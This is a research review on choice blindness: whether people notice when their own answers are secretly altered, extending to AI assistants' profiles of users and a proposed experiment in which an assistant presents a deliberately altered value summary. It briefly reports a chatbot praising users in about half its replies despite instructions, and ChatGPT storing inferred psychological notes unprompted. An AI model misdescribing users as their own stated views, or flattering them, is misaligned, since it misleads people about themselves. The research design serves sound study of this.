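# Measuring whether people adopt AI-proposed self-descriptions without noticing the substitution

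## What is being measured, and where the method comes from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often describe their users back to them. For example, a user might fill in a questionnaire about values with an assistant's help and answer that tradition matters little to them. The assistant then condenses the answers into a short profile, but describes the user as someone to whom tradition matters a good deal. When it asks whether the profile looks right, the user reads it and clicks "yes".

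The questionnaire answer is a self-report, which is what a person says about their own traits, values, attitudes, symptoms or past behaviour. The profile is a self-description, a wider term for any statement of what a person is like or believes, whoever wrote it. Here the two conflict, and the user has approved the profile, which they did not write. They may have missed the conflict, or they may have seen it and thought the assistant had a point. Researchers have to distinguish these cases to measure how often people adopt an assistant's description of them without noticing the difference.

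The main tool for measuring whether people notice a substituted self-description is the choice blindness experiment, which comes from psychology. Choice blindness is the failure to report that one's own earlier choice or answer has been replaced. In the experiment, a researcher secretly changes a person's answer, hands it back as the person's own and asks them to explain it.

### How assistants come to describe people

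An assistant can propose a self-description by repeating a user's answers, writing in the user's voice, or inferring a profile from what the user said about other matters.

Repetition happens constantly, and users mostly don't see it. ChatGPT keeps short notes about each user, called "memory", and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from 80 people who had donated their chat histories. ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without an explicit request from the user. About half (52%) had psychological content, for example that the user feared failure when making major career decisions. Most of the notes (84%) rested directly on what the user had said, but the rest did not. Users can review and delete the notes, but a note also stays in place if the user never looks at it, so an undeleted note is weaker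 evidence of acceptance than the click in the opening case.

Writing in the user's voice covers emails, applications, dating profiles and anything else a person sends under their own name. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a companion chatbot for about a month. A language model then answered questions as each participant, including personal ones such as what love means to them. The participants rated the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. On the personal questions, answers based on the person's own chats averaged 4.83, and answers written to be the person's opposite averaged 2.27. People could evidently tell a good imitation from a reversed one when they saw both, but someone checking a single draft has nothing to compare it with.

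The same study also tested how well the model could infer people's values. Using only the chats, the model filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire on each person's behalf, scoring 19 values, and the researchers compared the results with the person's own answers. The match was moderate. The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition, the reverse of the error in the opening case.

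### Four ways of arriving at "yes"

In an unnoticed substitution, the user approves the profile as a record of their own answer without knowing that it differs from what they said.

In open persuasion, by contrast, the user knows what they are being asked to give up. The assistant might point out that the user rated tradition low but has spent three evenings planning a family feast, and argue that the rating is inaccurate. The user may still give way too easily. In a considered change of mind, the user also knows about the gap between their answer and the assistant's description, thinks it over and concludes that their view has changed since they answered. Sometimes the user instead decides that they haven't changed, and that the assistant's description is a better account of how they have always been than their first answer was.

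That last possibility is real. Yun and colleagues showed each participant two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, and asked which fitted better. Five of the 20 picked the model's chart. Where the two sets of answers differed, the interviewers asked whether the gap showed a blind spot in the person's self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI. The five may have recognised something they had missed when they filled in the questionnaire, or they may have liked the model's picture of them more; we can't tell which from their choice of chart. They could see both charts when they chose, though, whereas the user in the opening case saw one profile and had to supply the other from memory.

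A substitution occurs when the person does not know that there is a difference to judge. Their sincerity and the truth of the new description have little to do with it. A click on "yes" does not show whether the user missed the change, weighed it and agreed, skimmed the text, or saw the error and did not bother to correct it. Asking "is this really what you think?" does not help much either, because a person who missed the substitution will sincerely answer that it is.

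To separate these cases, a researcher needs a record of what the person said first. The researcher must also change the description for reasons unconnected with the person, so that the new description's accuracy cannot explain why people agree with it. A deliberate swap meets this second condition, but an assistant's inferred profile does not, because the assistant might be right.

### The first choice blindness experiment

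*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced such a swap, using a card trick. Psychologists had long suspected that people's explanations of their own choices are partly guesswork. The classic evidence, from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, came from comparing groups, so it could not show that any one person's explanation was wrong. The new method was meant to show this for individuals.

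The researchers recruited 120 people, students and others, for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant saw 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. They knew that the experimenter would sometimes ask for their reasons, though not when. On three of the 15 trials, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the experimenter swapped the faces. The trick ran as follows:

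1. The experimenter held up two cards, one in each hand. Behind each visible card lay a hidden one showing the opposite face.
2. The participant pointed at the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the card that the participant had really chosen with his sleeve. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds.
4. The participant picked up the card, which now showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

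The researchers also varied the difficulty. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Half the groups saw swapped pairs that independent raters had judged fairly similar (5.7 on a ten-point scale), and half saw pairs that looked less alike (3.4).

The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and reported 46 of them (13%) at the time. This count was generous, since it included any sign that a person thought something had gone wrong with the choice, even if they didn't say the faces had been switched. Even with unlimited viewing time and dissimilar faces, the detection rate was at most 27%. More viewing time increased detection somewhat, but similarity made no measurable difference, which would be surprising if people were just confusing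 faces that looked alike.

In an interview, participants then answered increasingly specific questions, from what they thought of the experiment to whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. The experimenter next described the trick as a hypothetical study and asked those who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice such a switch. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. The researchers then debriefed participants, explaining what they had hidden and why. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could pick out the swapped photographs. Johansson and colleagues also counted these identifications as detections, even when the person picked out unswapped photographs as well, and the total still came to no more than 26% of swaps. The main objection to the method is that some participants may still have noticed a swap and kept quiet.

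Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap scored how emotional, detailed and certain participants' explanations were. They found no difference between explanations for a face the person had chosen and those for a face the person had rejected. The two kinds were about equally long, and people were no more likely to fail to give a reason after a swap. The one difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5% of cases. One man, for example, gave a short laugh and asked himself why he had picked someone who looked so masculine.

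*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), the doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, gives the full breakdown of what people said about the swapped faces. In 13.3% of cases, the reason named something that only the swapped-in face had. One man called the woman on his card "radiant" and added, "I like earrings!" The woman he had chosen wore none, as Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* points out. Johansson told the BBC's *Choice blindness* that the earrings cannot have been what drew the man to her. Another 11.2% of the reasons fitted only the original face, such as "Because she was smiling", said while holding a picture of a solemn woman. These speakers had kept some trace of their first choice, although they had not objected to the card.

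Raters could not firmly tie the remaining reasons, about three quarters of the total, to either face. A nice shape of the face, or more personality, could describe almost anyone. The researchers think it likely that most of these reasons were invented too, since people gave them while looking at a face they had turned down. That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment proves invented reasons in roughly one case in eight.

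It also concerned strangers' faces, which participants had no stake in. Later experiments turned to things people care about. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes four studies of political opinions in which participants did not correct roughly half of the altered answers. One participant had marked 93% agreement with bringing back a tax on the rich. When she was shown 15% as her answer, she explained that people should not be punished for earning more. AI researchers have since used the method too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes 50 people who compared pairs of texts and sometimes had to justify the one they had not chosen.

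### Outcomes that can come apart

"Falling for" an altered answer can mean several things, and an experiment has to record them separately. The basic unit is the altered trial, in which a person gets back a different answer from the one they gave. These trials are compared with untouched trials, in which people get their real answer back.

Noticing is the hardest outcome to observe because researchers see only what people report. In a concurrent report, a person says or shows that something is wrong when the altered answer appears. In a retrospective report, the person identifies the alteration only when asked afterwards. In covert detection, people notice the alteration but don't report it at the time, and they may or may not report it later. People also sometimes say that an untouched answer was altered, and a study that ignores these false alarms will count lucky guesses as noticing.

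Acceptance means letting the altered answer stand when it is presented, whether or not the person believes it. Confabulation means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones, such as reasons for an answer the person never gave. Adoption means giving an answer closer to the altered one when asked again without seeing it. Persistence is how much of that adoption remains after a delay, usually a week.

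The invented cases below all start from the profile in which tradition matters a good deal to someone who had said the opposite.

| What the person does | Reports a problem | Accepts | Confabulates | Adopts | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana skims the profile and clicks "yes". Asked again later, she rates tradition low. | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| Ben approves it and explains that family rituals keep him grounded. He rates tradition high that day and low a week later. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
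| Chloe says that she must have ticked the wrong box, and changes the answer back. | At once | No | No | No | – |
| Dev sees the error, lets it go, and mentions it when an interviewer asks. He still rates tradition low. | Only afterwards | Yes | No | No | – |
| Elif starts to explain why tradition matters to her, stops, and corrects the profile. She rates tradition somewhat higher that day and a week later. | At once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

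Without the interview, Ana and Dev would leave identical records, though only one of them missed the change. Cases like Chloe's are common in real data. Strandberg found that people who corrected an altered answer nearly always thought they had made a mistake or said they had changed their mind, and hardly anyone suspected interference. Chloe counts as having made a concurrent report because she noticed a wrong answer, but she did not notice that it had been substituted. An assistant that misreports people could go on doing so for a long time if its users correct it and blame themselves.

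Elif looks like the least plausible of the five, but the data include people like her too. In one of Strandberg's studies, some participants began to justify an altered answer and then corrected it. Their opinions still shifted a little towards that answer afterwards, unlike those of participants who corrected it straight away.

Accepting a swap can also have very different effects on memory, as two early computer versions of the faces experiment show. In one, Johansson reports, 20 students caught 12% of the swaps. A surprise memory test then asked which face in each pair they had preferred. They named their real choice in 76% of the swapped pairs and 87% of the untouched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, 20 students had to rate the returned face for attractiveness before moving on. They caught 39% of the swaps, but when they missed one, they later named their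 real choice only 33% of the time, against 92% for untouched pairs. Both groups missed most of the swaps, but only the students who rated the faces usually remembered the swapped face as their own choice, possibly because the others had barely looked at it. Even this is not adoption in the sense used here, since the test asked which face people had chosen before, not which one they would choose now.

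## Choosing which of a person's statements to alter

Before running a choice blindness test, a researcher must decide which of a person's answers to change and by how much. Changing a trivial answer would reveal little about how people treat descriptions of their values, and a very large change might look like a misprint. Since the first experiments with faces, researchers have altered people's moral and political opinions, ratings of politicians, reports of symptoms and admissions of past misconduct. The share of changes that participants noticed ranged from 12% to 85% across experiments, though much of that spread may come from how each team ran its test and counted the results.

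### Moral and political opinions

Strandberg recounts that two early critics of the faces experiment, James Moore and Patrick Haggard, suggested moral opinions as a more convincing test. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) followed this suggestion in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general moral principles. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

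The trick changed the statements but not the ratings. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with the original statements onto the first page of the survey. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had marked 8 beside "ought to be forbidden" would turn back and find an 8 beside "ought to be permitted".

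Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been altered. The experimenter also restated each position as a question, so that nobody could misread the number. Participants gave some sign of noticing 41% of the alterations at the time, and the debriefing interview raised the total to 47%. The answers they missed had moved by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they were not lukewarm. More than half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

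In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's ratings of political policies during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their agreement, from 0 to 100%, with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. As they did so, the experimenter watched and filled in a duplicate answer sheet that favoured the other side, then later stuck it over the original. On average, the 113 people in this group had 6.8 answers changed, by 36 points each. They each explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those.

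In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues adapted the Swedish test for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, three trained magicians interviewed 56 people, who noticed 40% of 131 alterations. Another 3,106 people completed an online version, including 2,472 in the group with altered answers. Each person saw four of their answers again, and in the altered group the website had changed the second and fourth. It reset answers above the midpoint to 40 out of 100 and answers below it to 60, moving each slightly to the other side. Participants then reported how confident they were in each answer and whether they would change it if they could. They wanted to change 45% of the altered answers but also about 7% of the untouched ones, so a few of the apparent detections were probably second thoughts or slips.

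The American experiments in Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), *Depolarizing American voters*, are a step further from self-description because participants judged other people. Shortly before the 2016 election, participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness and courage. In New York, experimenters moved the most one-sided ratings of 69 people towards the middle. One man had placed "experienced" 94% of the way towards Clinton. When he saw 59% instead, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. Participants corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed. In an online version, the experimenters moved five ratings towards the middle for each of 405 people, who corrected 41% of the altered ratings.

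### Symptoms and past conduct

A report about one's own body or past seems to have a firmer basis than an opinion, which can shift from one day to the next. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting* (2011), Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters told people who were not patients that they had rated two psychological symptoms relatively highly. The researchers checked in an interview whether participants noticed the misinformation, and had them rate the symptoms again immediately and a week later.

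*Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation*, from 2018, compared raising a person's rating with lowering it. The researchers altered two symptom ratings from each of 60 undergraduates, raising one and lowering the other, then interviewed the students about their symptoms. Close to 82% accepted the raised rating and 67% the lowered one. The students were also more likely to invent reasons for a raised rating (27%) than for a lowered one (8%), perhaps because recalling feeling unwell is easier than explaining why one felt fine. Some days later, they tended to report more of the symptom whose rating the researchers had raised.

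People proved much harder to mislead about their own misconduct. Sauerland, Schell and colleagues (2013), in *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, gave 67 people an 18-item questionnaire about rules they had broken, then asked them about four of their answers, two of which had been altered. Participants noticed 85% of the alterations at the time. In a second experiment, with 37 people and a week between questionnaire and interview, they noticed 64%. A week should hardly affect people's memory of their past conduct, but it gives them time to forget their answers. The drop therefore suggests that people catch some alterations by remembering what they answered, though the two experiments tested different people.

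None of these researchers altered a rating of personality or personal values, such as the tradition rating in the opening case. The moral principles come closest. Strandberg's 2020 review of the field lists faces, jam, tea, financial decisions, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and eyewitness reports, among other things, but neither personality nor value ratings. The list is selective and several years old, so later or lesser-known studies may have altered such ratings. A researcher who wants to alter a value rating should still estimate the noticing rate in a pilot rather than use one from studies of political views.

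### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Experiment | People with altered answers | The change | What counted as noticing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 160 | Statement reversed; missed answers had moved 4.4 points on a 9-point scale | Any sign at the time | 41% |
| Same | 160 | Same | Any sign at the time, or identifying the statement in the debriefing | 47% |
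| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | 113 | 36 points out of 100 on average | Correcting an answer under discussion | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 56 | Moved to the opposite side | Saying that something was wrong with the answer | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 2,472 | Reset to 40 or 60 out of 100 | Wanting to change the answer | 45% (7% for untouched answers) |
| Strandberg and colleagues, in person | 69 | Moved towards the middle | Correcting a rating under discussion | 12% |
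| Strandberg and colleagues, online | 405 | Five ratings moved towards the middle | Editing a rating when asked to check it | 41% |
| *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* | 60 | One rating raised, one lowered | Not accepting the rating in the interview | About 18% of people (raised), 33% (lowered) |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, same session | 67 | Two answers about past conduct | Noticing during the interview | 85% |
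| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, a week later | 37 | Two answers about past conduct | Noticing during the interview | 64% |

The last column can't be used to tell whether people know their misdeeds better than their politics, or their politics better than their symptoms. The symptom percentages are shares of people, while the others are shares of alterations. Some teams counted any hint of unease as noticing, and others counted only a corrected answer. Only the online Argentine figure can be compared with a rate for unaltered answers.

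The share of people who notice a substitution can change several-fold depending only on what counts as noticing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), 87 German school students chose between pairs of objects on a computer. After they chose between two classroom chairs, the computer showed them the one they had rejected. About 10% remarked on it when they wrote down their reasons. The researchers later told the students that some participants' choices had been altered, and asked whether theirs had been and, if so, for which pairs. This time 56% identified the chairs. Some of the additional students had probably noticed earlier and kept quiet, while others may have worked it out or guessed once they knew what to look for.

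The setting matters too. The two American experiments used the same 12 traits, but people corrected 12% of the alterations on paper and 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues point out that people know websites can malfunction, whereas they don't expect marks on paper to change. The online version also told people to review their answers because question order can influence them, which may have prompted them to look for errors. It took place closer to the election, when more people may have made up their minds.

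They also suggest that participants in New York committed themselves to the altered ratings by defending them aloud, whereas those online checked theirs in silence. This explanation fits poorly with a tablet experiment on political opinions that Strandberg and other colleagues published in 2018, in which people who had to explain their answers corrected more alterations than people who only confirmed them. The online figure is probably the better guide to the opening case, because an assistant's profile appears on a screen and often comes with a request to check it.

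### What predicts noticing

People are more likely to notice a change to an answer near either end of the scale. Hall and colleagues found this for both moral principles and current issues, and Rieznik and colleagues found it in both of their experiments. In the online experiment, people noticed about a quarter of the changes to their weakest opinions, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their strongest. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is "almost impossible" to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement. There is reason to doubt this, because participants in the moral survey missed 31% of the alterations to answers at the very ends of the scale.

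It is also hard to tell whether people notice because they hold the view strongly or because the answer has moved a long way. Reversing a statement on a nine-point scale effectively moves a 9 to a 1, a change of eight points, but a 6 only to a 4, a change of two. In the online Argentine test, answers of 100 and 55 both became 40, so the stronger answer again moved further. In both designs, the strength of the original answer completely determined the size of the change, so no analysis of the data can separate their effects.

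Two other experiments weakened the link between how strong an answer was and how far it was moved. In the Swedish election study, the experimenters chose by eye how far to move each answer. The answers that people corrected had moved no further than the ones they let stand. This suggests that the size of the move matters little, but the experimenters wanted a believable pattern and may have made large moves only where they would not stand out. In a 2019 study that Strandberg describes, software moved each political answer to a random position on the other side of the scale, so that a 99 could become a 1. People corrected 58% of these alterations, and did so more often when their original answer had been strong. This study is better evidence that strength itself matters, although strong answers still moved further on average.

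Confidence is even more strongly related to noticing, but probably because noticing an alteration lowers confidence. In the online Argentine test, people noticed about 85% of alterations when they reported low confidence in the answer and about 5% when they reported high confidence. They gave these ratings after the altered answer had appeared, and someone who sees an answer they don't recognise will naturally report low confidence in it.

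People's ratings of their own certainty have been poor predictors of whether they notice alterations. The 2019 study asked people how certain they were of each opinion and how important the issue was to them, and neither rating helped predict corrections once the researchers accounted for how strong the answer was. In the Swedish election study, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views missed alterations as often as everyone else. In the moral survey, people who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing alterations.

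Subject matter may be a more useful guide to which statements to alter. Argentines who supported the government were better at noticing changes to their answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at noticing changes to answers about accusations of corruption against the government. Each group seems to have been more alert to changes in the opinions central to its own political case. The same item can therefore be harder to alter unnoticed for some participants than for others.

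The study of school students also tested whether people notice more when a choice affects them personally. Half of them heard that their headmaster would use their preferences to decide on real changes at their school. Of these students, 11.1% noticed the swapped chair at the time, compared with 9.5% of the others. The later identification rates were 57.8% and 54.8%. With just over 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The choices also concerned furniture, which is a weak stand-in for a description of oneself.

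Sauerland and colleagues also tested 117 younger children, with mixed results. They compared questions about which toy a child liked better with factual questions, such as which of two animals was faster. In one analysis, children later identified 65% of the swaps after questions about liking and 55% after factual ones, but they had not reported significantly more at the time. When the swapped object was an eraser, seven- and eight-year-olds tended to notice more swaps after a question about liking, while nine- and ten-year-olds, if anything, noticed fewer. These experiments provide no reliable evidence that personal relevance affects whether people notice a swap, though it may still matter for statements about a person's values.

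### Doubt without a report

The confidence ratings from Argentina are more informative about the alterations that people did not report. Rieznik and colleagues found that 60% of the 816 participants who let both altered answers stand were less confident in both of those answers than in either of the untouched ones. If the alterations had made no difference, that order would be expected in only about one person in six.

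Part of this could be because the altered answers were all close to the midpoint, and people may feel less sure of moderate positions. The researchers therefore compared the unreported altered answers with unaltered answers from the same part of the scale. Average confidence was still lower for the altered answers, at 74 out of 100 against 80, and the difference appeared for each of the 12 statements.

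Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that some mental process registers the mismatch without the person being aware of it. The data also fit covert detection, in which the person notices the mismatch but doesn't report it, because a person could answer "no" to the question about changing an answer in both cases. Either way, the drop in confidence means that someone who lets an answer stand may not have fully accepted it as their own.

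### From altered answers to a changed vote

The choice of items matters more because altering an answer can affect more than what people say about that item. In Sweden, participants explained the altered answers, then counted with the experimenter how many answers favoured each coalition. 92% of them accepted a total that contradicted their earlier position. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100 mm line, it had moved by an average of 16 mm towards the altered result, compared with less than 2 mm in a control group with unaltered answers.

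Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching sides. That figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after, so it overstates the effect of the alterations. Ten percent of participants moved from a firm intention to vote for one side to a firm intention to vote for the other, and another 19% went from a firm intention to undecided.

In Argentina, none of the people interviewed in the street changed their vote, even those who had accepted answers that pointed to the other candidate. Online, 5% of the group with altered answers changed their intention, against 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But the online test was a weak attempt at persuasion. Only two answers were altered, and the website then told people that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed, whatever they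 had answered, whereas the Swedish participants had counted up the result themselves.

The street interviews were much closer to the Swedish procedure, so their result needs another explanation. Asking people to name their choice misses small shifts that a mark on a line would show, but if the Argentines had switched sides as often as the Swedes, five or six of the 56 would have done so. The politics also differed. The Swedish statements came from the published platforms of two coalitions, so people had good reason to vote for the coalition whose policies they favored. Argentina's parties do not divide neatly into left and right, and the researchers could not obtain detailed platforms, so they wrote statements about the outgoing president's record. Participants could accept the altered answers and still say, as some did, that the questions had missed what they really cared about. Others said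 they felt too strongly to vote for the other party. About half of the Swedes whose vote did not move gave a similar reason, citing their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

The American results are closer to Argentina's. People who accepted more moderate ratings of Clinton's and Trump's traits did not become more moderate about which candidate was more competent or which they preferred. A researcher who alters a rating of tradition should therefore separately measure any related decision, such as whether to host a family celebration, because accepting the altered rating may not affect it.

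### A rule for selecting items

The first step is a pilot in which people who will not take part in the main experiment answer the unaltered questionnaire twice, with the same gap between sittings as in the planned test. An item is unsuitable if answers to it vary widely between sittings, because a person could reasonably take an altered answer for their own. The pilot participants can also rate how much each item matters to them. Before the experiment with school students, 58 others rated possible changes to their school in this way, and the researchers altered the choice about chairs because chairs had received the highest ratings. A second, smaller pilot with real alterations can then identify items to drop because nearly everyone notices the alteration or nearly everyone misses it.

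Researchers should leave some answers unaltered in the main test. Reversing an answer at the midpoint of the scale changes nothing, so Hall and colleagues had to discard 36 of their 320 altered trials. Researchers should also avoid altering an item that closely matches another on the same page. If a profile describes someone as valuing tradition a great deal but caring nothing for family customs, they can spot the contradiction without remembering either answer. Symptoms are best left unaltered unless they are the subject of the study, since people may go on to report more of them. Strong opinions should be among the statements altered, because testing only weak ones would make people look more easily misled than they are.

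Hall and colleagues suggest moving all answers by an equal distance, so that strong opinions do not automatically move further. Assigning one of two distances at random would also show whether the size of the change matters. On a 100-point scale, software could lower any answer of 70 or more by either 55 or 70 points, and raise any answer of 30 or less by the same amounts. A rating of 20 for tradition would become 75 or 90. Every altered answer would then cross the midpoint and stay on the scale. These moves are larger than the Swedish average of 36 points, but a 36-point move would leave the most extreme answers on their original side.

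The direction of the change also needs balancing. Students accepted raised symptom ratings more readily than lowered ones. The Americans whose ratings were moved to the middle were told they were "open-minded", and Strandberg and colleagues note that these participants might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". The researcher can ask pilot participants which end of each scale they would rather be on, then move half of the altered answers towards that end and half away from it.

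## Having an assistant hand back an altered answer

In choice blindness studies so far, a person or a survey website has made the swap. The published experiment closest to the opening case is Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), in which people chose between texts written by AI models. Wu was interested in the workers who pick the better of two AI responses, because AI companies use their choices to train models. If these workers will defend a response they rejected, their recorded choices may be less reliable than the training method assumes.

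### Swapped choices between AI responses

Fifty paid research participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each saw 20 pairs of short AI responses side by side and selected the better one in each pair. On ten of these trials, a new page appeared less than a second later. It showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request for a written justification. The response shown was the one the person had selected on six of the ten trials and the one they had rejected on the other four.

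Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the swaps are not 200 independent observations. The other 39 people let all four of their swaps pass. An objection counted only if the justification said outright that the response was not the one selected, whereas Johansson and colleagues counted any sign of suspicion in the faces experiment and found a rate of 13%.

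Wu then used language models to judge which of the two responses each justification described, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the justification described | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither: the person objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response on the page ("accepted") | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the response on the page had one |
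| The response first selected ("recall") | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the selected response contained |
| Either or neither ("generic") | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The "accepted" justifications are the clearest confabulations. One participant had selected a response tracing Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response in its place, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The "accepted" label covers only some of the 182 swaps that people let stand.

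Wu interprets the "recall" justifications as implicit memory of the original choice. But people may instead have had their reasons ready when they chose, and typed them without reading the new page. If so, they missed the swap because they weren't looking, which is little evidence of whether they would take someone else's choice for their own. Only the 42 "accepted" justifications, 23% of those without an objection, show that someone read the swapped response and defended it.

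In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had never objected described the swap. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, they made up 40% of the participants. Wu concludes that people can be aware of a manipulation without resisting it. As with the school students who picked out the swapped chairs afterwards, it is unclear how many of the nine noticed at the time. Those who did may have kept quiet because paid participants gain little by reporting that a website seems broken. Counting only objections would have missed nine of the 20 people who showed any awareness.

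The 9% figure is a poor guide to how people would treat a profile of their own values. The texts were not about the participants, and many of the choices were probably close to arbitrary, since participants agreed with the dataset's recorded preferences only 56% of the time. Someone who barely prefers one paragraph to another has little reason to object when the two are swapped. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to notice the swap from memory, whereas professional annotation tools often show both.

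The swap also happened on a survey page, rather than in a conversation with an assistant that claimed to remember the participant's answer and could reply to an objection. Wu didn't ask participants to choose again later, so the experiment can't show whether anyone adopted the swapped preference.

### The missing study

No published experiment appears to have had an assistant alter what people said about their own values or traits and then present the result as their own answer. In the closest work, people judge profiles they know an AI wrote, such as the charts of values in Yun and colleagues' study. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), 20 people from one organisation compared an AI system's ratings of their communication style with their own. The comparison led participants to revise some of their own ratings, but they could see both versions.

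Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the other option, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. For one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose to 52% when its first answer gave no reasons. Simulated participants can't replace people in the missing study, because a model can reread its earlier answer in the conversation, while a person has to remember theirs.

### The steps

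*Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) offers a useful order of steps. Participants watched a short film, answered questions about it and justified answers that the researchers had secretly altered with stickers. Later they answered another questionnaire about the film. A test with an assistant could run as follows:

1. The participant rates 20 statements about their values from 0 to 100 on an ordinary web page. They give "Tradition matters to me" a 20.
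2. They do an unrelated task for 20 minutes.
3. An assistant opens a chat and summarises five of their answers, one of which the researcher has altered.
4. The assistant asks whether the summary is right. It then asks the participant to explain two of the answers, the altered one and an untouched one.
5. The chat closes, and the participant completes a fresh questionnaire on a plain page without the summary. They complete another a week later.
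6. The researcher asks what they noticed and then explains the swap, on terms that an ethics board has approved in advance.

A faithful summary might read:

> Here are some of the answers you gave earlier. Making your own decisions matters a great deal to you. Tradition matters little to you. You care a good deal about protecting nature. Becoming wealthy and being in charge of other people are not very important to you.

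The altered summary differs in one sentence:

> Here are some of the answers you gave earlier. Making your own decisions matters a great deal to you. Tradition matters a good deal to you. You care a good deal about protecting nature. Becoming wealthy is not very important to you, and neither is being in charge of other people.

The opening sentence is essential because it presents the text as a record of what the participant said. If the assistant wrote "I get the sense that tradition matters to you", it would be offering an opinion, and the participant could agree without missing a substitution.

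Turning numbers into words also creates ambiguity, because a person who answered 45 might think that "matters little" and "matters somewhat" describe them equally well. Pilot participants can mark where each phrase belongs on the scale, and the researcher can then use phrases whose ranges don't overlap. Showing the number ("you rated tradition 75 out of 100") would remove the ambiguity, but it would look less like an assistant's usual summary and might make the alteration easier to spot.

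### Choices within the steps

The longer the delay, the less people can rely on remembering their answers. Twenty minutes is a reasonable start, because few people will have changed their minds about tradition in that time. A week is closer to how an assistant uses stored notes, but by then some participants may agree with the altered summary because their views have changed. The group that receives no summary shows how common such changes are.

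The summary should be fixed text, at least in a first study. Having a model write its own summaries would be more realistic, but the researcher would have to control it through instructions, and models follow some kinds of instruction much better than others. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 messages between young adults and a chatbot that helped them reflect on their careers. In the larger of two studies, 72% of the chatbot's replies kept to a limit of two sentences, and its scripted endings appeared in 98% of sessions. The chatbot was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or reassured people in 52% of its replies, counting brief openers such as "Great". An instruction to stay neutral about an altered answer would be of the same kind as the instruction about agreeableness.

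Fixed text doesn't necessarily make an assistant less convincing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 150 people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and 50 others read a fixed AI-written text in the same chat window. Those who read the fixed text rated the assistant slightly less favourably, but the difference could be due to chance. A researcher could therefore let a model handle the greeting and small talk while software inserts the summary word for word.

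Reversing an answer gives the clearest test, since a person who rated tradition at 20 is very unlikely to have meant that it matters a lot. A softened answer, such as "tradition matters somewhat to you", may be closer to the mistakes found in real summaries, but it is harder to interpret because a participant may see it as a fair rounding of what they said. Researchers can assign reversed and softened versions at random if the pilot has shown that people can tell the softened phrase from the faithful one.

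The researcher must also decide whether people can see their original answers. Showing the answers beside the summary tests how carefully people compare two texts, while hiding them also tests memory, as in the opening case. A useful compromise is a link marked "See my earlier answers" that opens the unaltered answers. The software can log who uses it, which separates people who checked and still approved the summary from those who never checked.

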